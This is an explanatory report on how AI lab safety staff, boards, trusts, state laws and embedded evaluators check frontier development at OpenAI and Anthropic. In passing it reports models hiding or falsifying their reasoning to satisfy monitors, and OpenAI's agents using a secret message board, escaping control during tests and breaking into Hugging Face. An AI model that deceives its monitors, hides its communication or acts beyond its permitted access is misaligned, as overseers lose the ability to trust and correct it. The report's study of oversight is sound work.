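The headcounts are rough. LinkedIn listed more people at Anthropic in July than the roughly 5,300 the company reported for the end of September, so the true share of its staff who signed was probably a little above 10%. Such errors are too small to explain the difference between Anthropic and OpenAI. The difference could mean that worried people have gathered at Anthropic, or that employees sign more readily when their chief executive has signed.

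The 90% or more who didn't sign did not necessarily disagree with the letter. Some had not seen it on its first day, some never sign such things, and some may have wanted a stronger one. The signatures also don't measure the opinion of safety staff, because the copy of the list in *Pacing the Frontier* (akrolsmir, 2026) includes a recruiter and several salespeople. Even with their employers' support, 267 of the 1,134 signatories on that list (24%) signed anonymously.

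People with very different views signed the same text. Micah Carroll of OpenAI wrote that the world might urgently want a coordinated slowdown or even an indefinite ban. His colleague Vie McCoy was "not in favor of stopping", and Dean Ball, also at OpenAI, did not know whether slowing down would ever be necessary.

Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which argues that superintelligent AI would probably kill everyone, criticised the letter for this vagueness. He complained that "emerging risks" could refer to the recent security breaches or to machines replacing humanity. Thezvi agrees that the wording is deliberately ambiguous but defends it because it attracted more signatures. That defence is reasonable if the aim is to persuade Washington. As evidence of what employees believe, the letter shows that 1,224 people support having the option to slow down, but not how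 many of them want to use it.

### Two dozen anonymous sources

Four months later, anonymous insiders went much further, telling Axios that many employees at Anthropic and OpenAI no longer believed the strongest internal models could be safely released. Some insiders thought researchers could solve the problem, while others wanted the companies to stop training new models. The article, *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026), was published on 24 November and draws on more than two dozen sources familiar with debates inside the two companies.

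According to the sources, the most advanced models had become difficult or even impossible to control in internal tests. Some models hid their reasoning or wrote a misleading version of it to satisfy the people monitoring them. Employees also feared that executives would choose profits over safety, and several felt that executives no longer understood how serious the risks were.

OpenAI replied that it had adopted new safety requirements that could slow its releases. Anthropic said it might hold back "even when it costs us", and mentioned its delay to pretraining. IBTimes UK's *AI Staffers at Anthropic and OpenAI Reportedly Warn Unreleased Models* notes that the report includes no response from executives to the specific charge about profits.

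Anthropic also made a good point: "Keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe." The Hugging Face break-in happened during internal tests, so some insiders' proposal to reserve the best models for use within the companies would not have prevented it.

Two dozen people with direct knowledge are enough to establish that such a debate was going on. They can also support a claim about a model's behaviour if they observed it separately. If ten of them heard about the hidden reasoning at the same meeting, they count as one source for it.

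The anonymous sources who spoke to Axios can't establish how common their view is. Even if 25 of them were current employees, that would be about one in 640 of the people LinkedIn listed at the two companies in July. "Many employees" is an estimate by people worried enough to talk to a reporter. But if only 40 people had tested the models in question and 20 of them spoke to Axios, the report would reflect the best-informed opinion in the industry. Readers can't tell which is true because the sources' anonymity hides their jobs.

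Before each launch, a lab could anonymously ask all its safety staff whether they would release the model with its planned safeguards. If 60 of 80 said no, the board would learn more than it could from 1,224 signatures on a general request. Some staff might exaggerate their doubts to delay a launch, but the company could compare the answers from several launches with what later went wrong.

The report's immediate effect was political. IBTimes UK quotes Representative Greg Casar, a Texas Democrat, as saying that Americans "deserve to hear directly from these employees". Senator Brian Schatz of Hawaii said that delaying action until the following year was indefensible. Witnesses at a hearing could say which model had hidden its reasoning and which executive knew, if the law protected them.

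## Can a board or trust enforce what safety staff cannot?

A board can dismiss a chief executive who ignores safety warnings, but it then needs the employees to stay. OpenAI's board dismissed Sam Altman in November 2023. Most of the staff threatened to leave, and within five days the board agreed to take him back. OpenAI has since given a committee the narrower power to hold back a single model. A trust elects most of Anthropic's directors, though the founders and employees can together overrule it.

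### Five days in November 2023

At the time, a nonprofit controlled OpenAI's business, and the nonprofit's directors owed their duty to its mission, not to investors. The board's six members were Altman, president Greg Brockman, chief scientist Ilya Sutskever, and outsiders Adam D'Angelo, Tasha McCauley and Helen Toner. On Friday 17 November, Sutskever and the three outsiders dismissed Altman and removed Brockman as chair. Brockman resigned the same day.

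The board announced that Altman had been "not consistently candid in his communications" with it and that this had hindered its work. It gave no examples and did not mention safety.

Investors pressed for Altman's return over the weekend, but the board appointed its second interim chief executive in three days. Microsoft, OpenAI's largest investor, had no board seat, but on Monday it announced that it would hire Altman and Brockman to run a new research group. More than 700 of OpenAI's roughly 770 employees then signed a letter threatening to join them there unless the directors reinstated the two men and resigned. Sutskever signed it too, three days after voting for the dismissal. Late on Tuesday the two sides agreed that Altman would return. Of the four directors who had dismissed him, only D'Angelo kept his seat.

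Safety was part of the dispute but doesn't seem to have been the main cause. In a 2024 podcast interview, Toner said Altman had given the board inaccurate information about the company's formal safety processes. She also complained that the directors had learned about the launch of ChatGPT from Twitter, and that Altman had not told them he owned OpenAI's start-up fund. OpenAI's new directors hired the law firm WilmerHale to review the dismissal. The firm attributed the dismissal to a loss of trust, not to concerns about product safety, the pace of development or the company's finances. The new directors had got their seats through the settlement that brought Altman back, and OpenAI published only a summary of the review.

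In October 2025, Sutskever testified in Musk v. OpenAI, Elon Musk's lawsuit over the company's move away from its nonprofit origins. He said he had written a 52-page memo for the outside directors, accusing Altman of a "consistent pattern of lying" and of setting executives against each other. Much of his evidence came from one colleague, the chief technology officer Mira Murati, and he had not checked all of it with the people involved. In reaching the board's decision, the outside directors therefore relied heavily on two of Altman's subordinates, one of whom publicly changed sides within days.

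Employees had enormous power because OpenAI was worth little without them, and they used that power to restore management. The nine in ten who signed did not necessarily oppose caution. Some trusted Altman or feared that the company would collapse. Many also stood to make money from a share sale that OpenAI was arranging at a valuation of about $86bn. The signatories complained that the directors had never given them written evidence for their allegations. A board that could show that a product had launched despite failing a safety test might have kept more of the staff on its side.

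Customers also began to leave. TheWrap's *After OpenAI's Chaos, Anthropic Has An Opportunity* describes how companies that had built their products entirely on GPT-4 looked for a second supplier, which benefited Anthropic. According to the employees' letter, the directors had told OpenAI's leaders that letting the company be destroyed "would be consistent with the mission". That position is coherent for a nonprofit that fears its own technology. But Microsoft was ready to hire the staff, so the work would probably have continued there, outside the nonprofit's control.

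### The power to stop one model

Dismissing a chief executive forces everyone at a company to take sides. Staff and investors have less reason to revolt if the board delays a model by a month, because people keep their jobs. In December 2023 OpenAI published guidelines that let its board withhold a model even if executives considered it safe, according to Entrepreneur's *OpenAI Introduces New Governance Model for AI Safety Oversight*.

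The Safety and Security Committee was much weaker at first. When OpenAI announced it in May 2024, the committee could only make recommendations to the full board, and Altman was one of the four directors leading it (OpenAI, 2024). Five senior employees also sat on it, including the heads of preparedness and safety systems. Safety managers therefore served alongside directors, but one of those directors was Altman, their boss.

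That September the committee became an independent committee of the board, without Altman. OpenAI's *An update on our safety & security practices* (2024) names Zico Kolter, a professor of machine learning at Carnegie Mellon University, as chair. The other members were D'Angelo, the retired general Paul Nakasone and Nicole Seligman, a former general counsel of Sony. The committee, "along with the full board", could delay a release until the company had dealt with safety concerns. This wording doesn't make clear whether the committee could delay a release if the rest of the board disagreed.

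OpenAI's restructuring in October 2025 clarified the power of its Safety and Security Committee. The company needed the attorneys general of Delaware and California, who oversee charities in their states, not to object, and it accepted conditions from both. The nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, appoints the directors of the business and can remove them. The committee is part of the foundation and can order safeguards, up to halting a release, even if the company's own risk thresholds would allow it. This goes further than the Preparedness Framework published six months earlier, under which the committee could review decisions but only the board could reverse them.

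Another condition requires the company's directors to consider only the mission, not shareholders' profits, when they decide matters of safety and security. A director who votes to delay a model can therefore cite this condition to investors who object. OpenAI also has to give Delaware's attorney general advance notice of major changes to its governance, so it can't abolish the committee without telling the attorney general first.

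Outsiders don't know whether the committee has ever stopped a release. Kolter told the Associated Press in November 2025 that it could ask for a delay until certain safeguards were in place. He declined to say whether it had ever halted or changed a release, because its proceedings are confidential.

OpenAI's decision to hold back GPT-6.1 Astra doesn't settle the question, because it's unclear whether the committee influenced it. *OpenAI delays new AI model over security concerns* (Beaumont, 2026) attributes the decision to the company's researchers. Neither that article nor CBS News' *OpenAI holds off on releasing new model over safety concerns* mentions the committee. The committee may have played no part, or executives may have held the model back partly because they expected its members to object. Minutes of the committee's meetings could show which is true, but OpenAI doesn't publish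 them.

### What Anthropic's trust controls

Anthropic created its Long-Term Benefit Trust in 2023. According to Anthropic's *The Long-Term Benefit Trust*, the trust is an independent body of five trustees with expertise in AI safety, national security, public policy and social enterprise, and Anthropic has tried to insulate the trustees from any financial interest in the company. The trust holds a special Class T share that carries no right to profits. The share lets the trust elect four of Anthropic's seven directors, according to The Tech Portal's *Anthropic opens at $111.50, breaching $2Tn valuation, but has pared gains since* (2026). The trust can also remove the directors it elects.

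The trust cannot dismiss the chief executive or any other employee, as an Anthropic spokesperson told TheWrap in 2023. NDTV Profit's *Can An AI Trust Fire The CEO?* finds no such power in the 2026 prospectus either. The trust also does not run the company or set its strategy.

| Decision at Anthropic | Who makes it |
| --- | --- |
| Who fills four of the seven board seats | The trust |
| Who fills the other three | Shareholders, with the founders controlling 50.1% of the vote |
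| Who is chief executive | The board |
| Whether a model meets the safety policy | The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer |
| Whether to change the safety policy | The board, after consulting the trust |
| Whether to accept a Risk Report that relies heavily on competitors' behaviour | The board and the trust, which must both approve |

OpenAI's committee could itself order the company to delay a model, but Anthropic's trustees would have to act through others. If they wanted to hold back a model due out on Friday, they could ask the chief executive to wait or ask four directors to order a delay. If the directors refused, the trustees could replace them, and the new directors could give the order or dismiss the chief executive. But the trustees would need to find people willing to join the board of one of the world's most valuable companies to overrule its management, and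 they would probably not find them by Friday.

The trust's majority on the board is also recent. In April 2026 Anthropic announced that directors appointed by the trust made up most of the board. Ewan Kingston, a professor of business ethics, noted that one of them, Jay Kreps, stepped down the next month. By Kingston's count, that left three directors elected by the trust and three by stockholders. He found it hard to tell which directors Anthropic counted as the trust's.

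People outside the trust can change its powers or overrule it. Under what Anthropic called "failsafe" provisions, a large enough supermajority of stockholders could change those powers without the trustees' consent. According to thezvi, the prospectus for the listing also lets the founders and employees together overrule the trust. Business Standard's *Anthropic seeks 50.1% voting control for co-founders ahead of IPO* (2026) had described the planned employee shares as a tie-breaker on some corporate issues.

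Thezvi explains that employees' special voting shares are almost entirely proportional to the ordinary shares they have pledged to charity. An early engineer who has pledged a fortune could therefore have thousands of times as many votes as a safety researcher who joined last year.

One can reasonably argue for a check on the trust, since a handful of trustees could make a serious mistake and no voter could remove them. But if the trust appointed directors to dismiss Dario Amodei, the check might let Anthropic's founders and a loyal workforce undo that with their votes, much as OpenAI's staff reversed Sam Altman's dismissal by threatening to resign. Gillian Hadfield, a law professor who spoke with Anthropic while it was designing the trust, told TheWrap "Yes, I think we could" when asked in 2023 whether something like the OpenAI crisis could happen there.

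### What the stock-market listing changed

The listing transferred voting power to Anthropic's founders. *Anthropic Prepares Supervoting Power for Founders as it Readies for Mega-IPO* (Weinberg and Pau, 2026) reports that they previously had no extra votes and that years of fundraising had reduced their stake to a small minority of the shares. Founder LLC, a company the seven founders run, now holds a single share with 50.1% of the vote on ordinary matters, however many new shares Anthropic issues. Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO* reports that each founder also has about 1.6% of the vote through personal holdings, which brings their combined total to about 61%.

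Amodei and the other six founders control the special share together. Libnanews' *Anthropic* explains that each founder has one vote on how to use it and a majority normally decides, so any four can direct 50.1% of the company's votes. If fewer than three eligible founders remain for 90 consecutive days, the arrangement starts to wind down, and Anthropic cancels the share after another 450 days. The trust keeps its right to appoint directors.

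After that, directors will serve staggered three-year terms, according to The Standard's *Who controls powerful AI?*. Staggered terms make a hostile takeover harder, because a buyer can't replace every elected director in one year.

Public investors can't outvote the founders or the trust. A critical Los Angeles Times commentary, *Anthropic says its goal is to help humanity* (2026), objects that buyers have to take it on faith that the founders will do the right thing. Investors' lack of voting control partly helps safety, because those who dislike a delay can't elect a board that would end it. But shareholders sometimes ask for more safety. Activist investors raised children's safety at Meta's annual meetings for years, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic leaders to control AI lab via 'Founder LLC'*. Meta resisted them, and in August 2026 agreed to pay up to $18bn to resolve the matter.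 Investors with similar worries about Anthropic couldn't win a vote against the founders either.

Anthropic's directors had a duty to the public before the listing, because the company was already a public benefit corporation. Directors of such a company must balance shareholders' financial interests, the interests of people whom the company affects, and a stated public purpose. They may therefore vote to delay a profitable model, but the duty doesn't oblige them to. OpenAI's directors are under a stricter rule, since they must make safety decisions without considering profit.

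Listing does make it easier to sue over that balance. Under Delaware law, shareholders of an unlisted public benefit corporation can sue only if they own at least 2% of its shares, but $2m worth is enough if the company is listed. At Anthropic's offer price of $83, that is about 24,000 shares, which a few long-serving employees could easily own between them. They would still struggle to win, because the law protects directors who make an informed and disinterested decision that a sensible person could approve.

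Anthropic also had to tell investors what could go wrong. Risk factors fill 93 of the filing's 335 pages, according to Boston 25 News' *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include blowback from runaway AI*. Anthropic warns that AI could progress "beyond our ability to evaluate and safeguard new models". NDTV Profit's *Anthropic S-1 Confronts Doomsday* reports that the company also acknowledges it may misjudge whether a model is safe enough to release. These warnings don't commit Anthropic to slowing down, and they mainly protect it from investors who might later claim it hid the danger. A safety researcher can still make some use of them. If she tells a director that testing has fallen behind training, the director can hardly reply that nobody foresaw the problem.

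### Are the overseers independent?

Anthropic's trustees own no shares in the company, but Weinberg and Pau report that it pays them hundreds of thousands of dollars a year. In August 2026 one trustee, Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, left to become Anthropic's chief global affairs officer. There is no evidence that he was lenient with the company beforehand, but trustees who might hope for a senior job there have a reason not to make enemies at the company.

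Cuéllar's departure left three trustees of the usual five: the global health leader Neil Buddy Shah, the national security specialist Richard Fontaine, and Ben Bernanke, a former chair of the Federal Reserve. Kingston thought the trust had too little expertise in keeping control of AI systems, though he noted that Bernanke had endorsed a book that warns of human extinction. Thezvi calls the trust "a good governance body, not an AI safety body". These trustees could probably tell if an executive misled them, but might not recognise a badly designed test.

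Directors have more direct financial ties. Anthropic's board has a safety and risk committee, whose members in October 2026 were Vas Narasimhan, the head of the drug company Novartis, and Chris Liddell, a former White House official. Financial Express reports that Liddell proposed to buy $3m of shares in the offering. A charitable fund set up by Reed Hastings, the lead independent director, expressed interest in buying up to $300m of shares. It is normal for directors to own shares, and the fund's gains would go to charity, but Liddell and Hastings may now have a reason to worry about the share price when they consider a delay.

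The trust's control of the board makes Anthropic a "controlled company" under Nasdaq's rules, so it is exempt from having a fully independent committee to nominate directors. The Standard reports that Anthropic used the exemption to put its president, Daniela Amodei, on that committee.

At OpenAI, Kolter sits on the foundation's board but attends the company's board meetings only as an observer, which gives him some distance from management. But the foundation held about 26% of the company after the restructuring, a stake then worth about $130bn. If a halted launch cut the company's value by 1%, the foundation would have about $1.3bn less to spend on its charitable work.

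### What do the overseers know?

Both bodies depend on management for most of their information. OpenAI promised in 2024 that company leaders would brief the committee on safety tests before major releases, and that the safety and security teams would also update it regularly. The second promise may matter more, because a committee that hears only from executives learns of a problem after they have decided how to present it.

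OpenAI's agents were using their secret message board for weeks before the Hugging Face break-in, and the leaders who later handled the incident did not know. A committee of part-time directors was even less likely to find out. The committee could have stopped the tests only if somebody had told it what the on-call staff had seen, or if it had asked how the company was monitoring the tests.

Anthropic's trustees often attend board meetings and advise on safety and policy, according to Weinberg and Pau. But since version 3.0 of the company's safety policy, they normally receive a Risk Report only after the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer have approved it. By then the trustees may have to ask the company to withdraw a model, which is harder than asking for a delay because customers already depend on the model.

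Either company could reduce the problem by letting its safety staff send objections directly to the overseers before a launch. Staff could then call on the overseers' formal authority, and their objections would give the overseers a reason to use it.

### Would they accept the cost?

OpenAI's old board had clear legal authority and was prepared to see the company badly damaged. It failed because employees and Microsoft could take the business elsewhere without needing a vote. The Anthropic founders' 50.1% would not help in that situation, because it protects the company from its shareholders but not from losing its engineers, customers or suppliers of computing power.

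Anthropic can easily afford a short delay. According to The Tech Portal, the company has committed to about $895bn of purchases and leases, nearly all for computing, with about $70bn due within 12 months. It had $132bn in cash and short-term investments at the end of September, before any proceeds from the share sale. If trustees asked for six more weeks of testing, executives couldn't credibly claim that the delay would ruin the company.

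The trustees might believe that a two-year halt was right and still hesitate to order it, because it could bankrupt Anthropic and send its researchers to less careful rivals. Anthropic took in about $17bn in the third quarter, or $68bn a year at that rate, and has about $825bn of commitments to meet after the first 12 months, so it needs much higher revenue to pay for them. NDTV Profit notes that many of the costs are fixed while revenue depends on how much customers use the models, so slower growth could lead to default.

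Hindustan Times' *Anthropic CEO vows not to compromise on AI safety after record IPO* reports that, on the day of the listing, Amodei promised Anthropic would take "as long as is necessary" to train and release its models and would not bend to business or political pressure. The prospectus is more cautious. In thezvi's reading, Anthropic will let in embedded evaluators whatever other labs do, but will slow development only if the rest of the industry does too. Investors bought shares on the terms in the prospectus. If Amodei or a successor broke his promise, the trustees could complain to the directors or replace them, but could not stop a training run themselves.

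## Can law and outside assessors give safety staff more power?

California can now fine a large lab for breaking its own safety framework, and it protects some employees who report a breach to the state attorney general. Embedded assessors can check an employee's concern against the company's records. Both let safety staff report concerns to someone who doesn't work for the chief executive. But investigations and assessments take weeks or months, so they are unlikely to stop a release due within days.

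### When a framework becomes a legal duty

California's SB 53 took effect on 1 January 2026. Jenner & Block's *California Continues To Lead On AI With New Legislation And Enforcement Steps* (2025) describes it as the first US law to regulate developers of frontier models. The largest developers must publish a framework for managing catastrophic risk and follow it. They must also publish a report with each new frontier model and send California summaries of the risks from their internal use of models.

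The law defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable risk that a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1bn of damage, in a single incident. The incident must also be of a kind the law lists, such as a cyberattack carried out without meaningful human oversight.

Under SB 53, California enforces a safety framework that the company writes itself. If the company releases a model whose filters fall short of a numerical standard in its framework, it now breaks the law as well as its promise. The attorney general has little to enforce if the framework requires only "appropriate" filters, so the law gives a lab's lawyers a reason to remove the number. The company may also weaken its framework, as long as it publishes any material change, with its reasons, within 30 days.

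New York has followed with the RAISE Act and Illinois with SB 315. The RAISE Act is similar to California's law but gives companies less time to report an incident. The European Union's AI Act applies to companies that offer their models in Europe, even if they are based elsewhere.

| Law | Whom it covers | Main duties | Start | Maximum fine |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| California, SB 53 | Developers that train a model with more than 10²⁶ operations; the strictest duties apply above $500m in annual revenue | Publish and follow a framework; report serious incidents, usually within 15 days | 1 January 2026 | $1m per violation |
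| New York, RAISE Act | Large frontier developers, also above $500m in revenue | Publish and follow a framework; report incidents within 72 hours | 1 January 2027 | $1m for a first violation, $3m for later ones |
| EU AI Act | Providers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk", which the law presumes above 10²⁵ operations | Assess and reduce the risks; secure the model; report serious incidents | Duties from 2 August 2025, fines from 2 August 2026 | 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15m, whichever is higher |

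The EU's Code of Practice explains how a company can meet these duties. Companies that sign it agree to write a safety framework, report to the EU's AI Office on each model and, with some exceptions, bring in independent evaluators. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed the code. xAI signed only the safety chapter and Meta refused to sign, but both must still comply with the Act. SB 53 requires companies to describe their use of outside evaluators but doesn't require them to use any.

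A fine adds to the cost of breaking a promise, but the American fines are tiny. Anthropic took in $17bn in the third quarter of 2026, so a $1m fine would equal less than eight minutes of its revenue. If revenue continued at that rate for a year, the EU's maximum fine would be about $2bn, which could change a decision. The European Commission can also restrict a model or withdraw it from the European market, a power no safety officer at a lab is known to hold alone.

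### The GPT-5.3-Codex complaint

On 5 February 2026, OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model and the first model it treated as High in cybersecurity. The Midas Project, a watchdog group, then accused OpenAI of breaking SB 53, which had been in force for about six weeks. The group alleged that OpenAI's framework required safeguards at that level against the model itself misbehaving, for example by deceiving its overseers, and that OpenAI had released the model without them.

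OpenAI answered that the wording was ambiguous and that it had meant to require those safeguards only when a model combined High cyber ability with long-range autonomy, the ability to work independently for long periods. Indirect tests had not shown such autonomy in GPT-5.3-Codex, and internal experts, including the Safety Advisory Group, agreed. The company said it was confident that it complied with SB 53.

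OpenAI's reading is possible, and a model that can't act alone for long does need less protection against its own misbehaviour. But OpenAI wrote the unclear clause and then interpreted it in its own favour. A safety researcher who had argued for the other reading before the launch would probably have got the same answer from the company. A court could give an independent reading, but only if the attorney general brought a case, since SB 53 lets nobody else seek its fines.

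In September, after the release of Astra, the Midas Project made a second allegation. It alleged that OpenAI had committed to publishing risk assessments, including for "loss of control" dangers, and had not done so (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI may have violated California’s AI safety law with latest model releases*). This claim should be easier to settle than the first, because it concerns whether OpenAI published specific documents.

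### California goes to court

On 16 November 2026, California sued OpenAI over the Hugging Face attack. The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that the company assured the public that it tested models under strict control and constant oversight, when it had missed or ignored signs that its agents had escaped. The suit brings claims under the state's Unfair Competition Law and its public nuisance law. An unfair competition claim can rest on any misleading statement to the public, including assurances that a company never wrote into its framework.

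California's complaint against OpenAI cites more than 80 occasions when the company lost control of its agents during testing. IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* notes that OpenAI reported these cases itself and that they are not 80 confirmed cyberattacks. No court has ruled on the allegations. OpenAI replied that the suit appeared to single it out for a problem that every major lab had identified, and it denied stonewalling the investigation.

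The state wants $2,500 from each defendant for each violation. If a court counted each of 80 episodes as one violation by each of the two named defendants, the total would be $400,000, though courts can count violations in other ways. The state also wants OpenAI to give up any profits from the alleged misconduct and a judge to order changes, and these demands matter more than the penalties.

In *California sues OpenAI over AI agents hacking a software platform* (Myrow, 2026), Stanford law professor Daniel Ho says a judge could order better monitoring, and that discovery, in which each side must hand over relevant documents, could produce a fuller account of what happened. Discovery could help safety staff a good deal. The two employees who emailed OpenAI's executives about monitoring could not make them act, but a court could make the company produce the emails and make the executives explain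 their answer under oath, though a settlement before trial could keep all of this private.

Other plaintiffs want courts to go further. Tom's Hardware's *California subpoenas OpenAI over rogue AI agents conducting hacking attacks* reports that Florida's attorney general asked for a temporary injunction against OpenAI's frontier work unless a third party oversees it. In Scientific American's *Why I’m Suing OpenAI, the Creator of ChatGPT*, a plaintiff in Hawaii asks for a pause until OpenAI adopts safety measures it has itself called necessary, including restoring its commitment of "20 percent of resources" to safety research. That overstates OpenAI's 2023 pledge, which covered only computing power. A court would also have to decide whether a member of the public can enforce a company's announcement.

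### Who may report what, and to whom?

SB 53 protects an employee from retaliation only if her job includes assessing, managing or addressing the risk of "critical safety incidents". These include a loss of control that causes death or injury, and a theft of model weights that leads to harm. She must also have reasonable cause to believe that the company's activities pose a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk, or that the company has broken SB 53.

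The second ground makes a clear framework more useful to safety staff. The failures before the Hugging Face attack might not have counted as a catastrophic danger, since nobody expected 50 deaths or $1bn of damage. But if a framework promised constant monitoring and the company switched that monitoring off, an employee could report a breach of the law without showing how much harm might follow.

A safety employee can take her concern to the attorney general, a federal authority, a manager, or a colleague with the power to investigate it. The attorney general's office invites anyone with relevant information to use its online reporting page, according to the Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026). Large developers must also run an anonymous internal reporting channel and tell the person who used it what they are doing about the report. The 2024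 open letter on the right to warn had proposed something similar.

Luskin (2025), in *California's New AI Law Misses the Mark on Whistleblower Protections*, objects that the law leaves out contractors, consultants, external auditors and employees whose work doesn't directly address these risks. Jacob Coxon, who worked on pretraining, would probably not have qualified. Luskin also thinks people should be able to report dangers well short of catastrophe, and she faults the law for not providing compensatory and punitive damages, which matter to someone who could lose millions of dollars in unvested shares. Winshell (2025), in *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections*, attributes some of the weakness to late amendments that narrowed eligibility.

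California's general whistleblower law protects any employee, including those outside the safety teams, who reports a suspected breach of the law to the government or to a manager. An engineer could report that her company had ignored its framework, because SB 53 makes that illegal. The general law wouldn't protect her if she reported a legal launch because she thought it was reckless. SB 53 doesn't protect disclosures to journalists or outside assessors.

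European law protects whistleblowers more broadly in some respects. Since August 2026 the EU's whistleblower directive has covered breaches of the AI Act. It protects contractors as well as employees and, in some circumstances, people who go public. A researcher in San Francisco can write to the AI Office, but if her employer then fires her, the directive may not help her much in a Californian court.

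### Fired for talking to assessors?

OpenAI's firing of three safety researchers around the start of October 2026 shows why the lack of protection for talking to assessors matters. Tomek Korbak says the company told him it fired him over how he had communicated with METR. "To be clear, talking to METR was my job," he wrote in a post that The Indian Express reproduces. Mikita Balesni says he was told in his exit call that he had been "speaking too much to third party safety organizations", according to KJZZ. He took this to imply that he had leaked intellectual property, which he denies.

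OpenAI says the breach of trust went beyond what the three fired researchers had described, in a statement that Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after ‘significant breach of trust’* prints at length. The company says it has never dismissed anyone for raising concerns. It gave no details because it generally keeps employment matters private. A company needs to stop employees from giving away its technology, but outsiders can't tell whether these three did so.

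Whether SB 53 protects Korbak could depend on why OpenAI fired him. The law might protect him if he was fired, as he believes, for warning managers about a catastrophic risk, but it wouldn't if he was fired for what he told METR, even if everything he told METR was true and important. A colleague who saw him fired for that might reasonably decide to say less to the next assessor.

A lawsuit against xAI may soon test how Californian courts treat such claims. Berg (2026), in *Former XAI Engineer Says He Was Fired Over Safety Warnings*, reports that a former engineer sued the company in June, claiming it had fired him for repeatedly raising concerns about its chatbot, Grok.

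### What Anthropic promised and did

Outside testing used to happen mostly around a launch. In the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Survey Responses* (2025), OpenAI described giving outside organisations early versions and final launch candidates of its o3 model. Testers with this access can report how a model behaves, but they can't see how the company trained it or what staff said about it.

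In September 2026 Dario Amodei proposed bringing evaluators inside the labs, with access comparable to an employee's. On 12 September Sam Altman pledged that OpenAI would do the same.

Anthropic's first choice of embedded evaluator was the consulting firm Accenture, whose AI business, Faculty, would lead the work. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* notes that Anthropic pays directly for the work and already runs a joint business group with Accenture. A group of evaluators had argued in an open letter that embedded evaluators shouldn't have other significant business with the labs they assess.

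The arrangement with METR, a nonprofit, is much stronger. According to Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*, six METR employees have company hardware, office space and roughly the same access to internal systems as Anthropic's own risk assessors. They can't access customer data, legally privileged information or model architecture. Anthropic can't veto METR's findings, but it can require narrowly defined redactions. METR may question these in public without revealing the redacted material.

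Anthropic also encourages its staff to share information with METR as they would with colleagues who work on alignment, according to UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access*. This may be the most useful term for safety staff, because it makes talking to an assessor part of their normal work.

METR is the only assessor with this much freedom. Anthropic has set up three tiers of assessors, and those in the lowest, such as the biosecurity group SecureBio, do narrow reviews and need permission to publish. The company also still chooses its assessors. Earlier that week, Reuters had reported that both labs wanted significant control over what reviewers could publish, but a person familiar with the talks said that Anthropic had since become more open.

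### OpenAI's November pilot

OpenAI had already tried a stricter version. Between 21 July and 11 August, METR and Redwood Research each sent one researcher to examine its monitoring system. CNA's *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review* reports that OpenAI accompanied both researchers on site and that their company-issued devices never left the premises. OpenAI received a 61-page report, while the public got a broad summary. The two organisations could not independently disclose what OpenAI had redacted.

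The pilot OpenAI announced on 16 November is larger and in some ways more open. The terms differ for each of the four assessors, as thezvi explains using their announcements and OpenAI's. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) adds details about how OpenAI controls access.

| Assessor | Task | Access and contact with staff | Publication |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
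| Apollo Research | Find out whether models could secretly work against their developers, and whether safeguards would detect it | Six people for four months; selected models and records; staff whom OpenAI has approved | Two reports; OpenAI may request redactions of confidential information |
| METR | Look for misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run | Model versions, activity records and monitoring records from that run | Findings, after OpenAI redacts confidential information |
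| Transluce | Judge the quality and coverage of OpenAI's alignment tests | Six weeks; models, documents and researchers that OpenAI has approved | No public results about internal-only models |
| Goodfire | Study what happens inside models, to monitor and debug training | "Deep access" to internal models and systems | Some findings, though OpenAI's own researchers are the main audience |

These tasks are useful. Among other things, Apollo will test the claim that models have not attempted subversion during internal use, which nobody could check from outside. METR sets its own priorities within its one training run. OpenAI has also preliminarily agreed to a second, broader METR assessment of its monitors, but the two have not yet settled its scope.

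Goodfire's role is closer to technical help than to oversight, and Thezvi compares it to contract work. Thezvi also relays a report that OpenAI had considered buying the firm for more than $5bn. Goodfire reportedly declined, which is some evidence of independence.

### Is this employee-level access?

Critics say OpenAI has not delivered what Altman promised, and judging by the published terms, they are right. An employee can usually talk to any colleague, but only two of the four assessors seem to be allowed to talk to employees, according to Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety group Nightingale, quoted in Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). None of the assessors has access to Slack, where staff discuss their work.

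If an employee whom OpenAI hasn't approved contacts Apollo, their agreement also requires Apollo's assessors to inform OpenAI before they have a substantive conversation. Apollo can't publish what an employee says unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo may say so and explain how the refusal limits its conclusions.

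Mother Jones, whose parent organisation is suing OpenAI, objects that a truly independent investigation wouldn't give OpenAI the final say on much of what the investigation examines. Korbak called Altman's pledge "an awkward overpromise that the company wants to quietly walk back", as quoted in HeadTopics' *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*. Thezvi welcomes the four projects but complains that none checks whether OpenAI follows its own safety practices and commitments.

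OpenAI replied that no standards for embedded assessments exist yet and that it expects to deepen its relationships with assessors. It said assessors can ask to speak to employees not on the approved list, and can ask the company for a statement about anything they learn informally. Lama Ahmad, who leads its frontier assurances work, said OpenAI was giving assessors access to the tools and models that matter most for assessing key safety claims.

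Some restrictions are sensible. A model's architecture is valuable to competitors, and assessors who work with several labs could accidentally pass secrets between them. Asking OpenAI to confirm an employee's claim can also keep Apollo from publishing a rumour. But Anthropic has similar secrets and a similar fear of leaks, and it let METR talk to its staff much more freely, so the restrictions on conversation are hard to defend as necessary.

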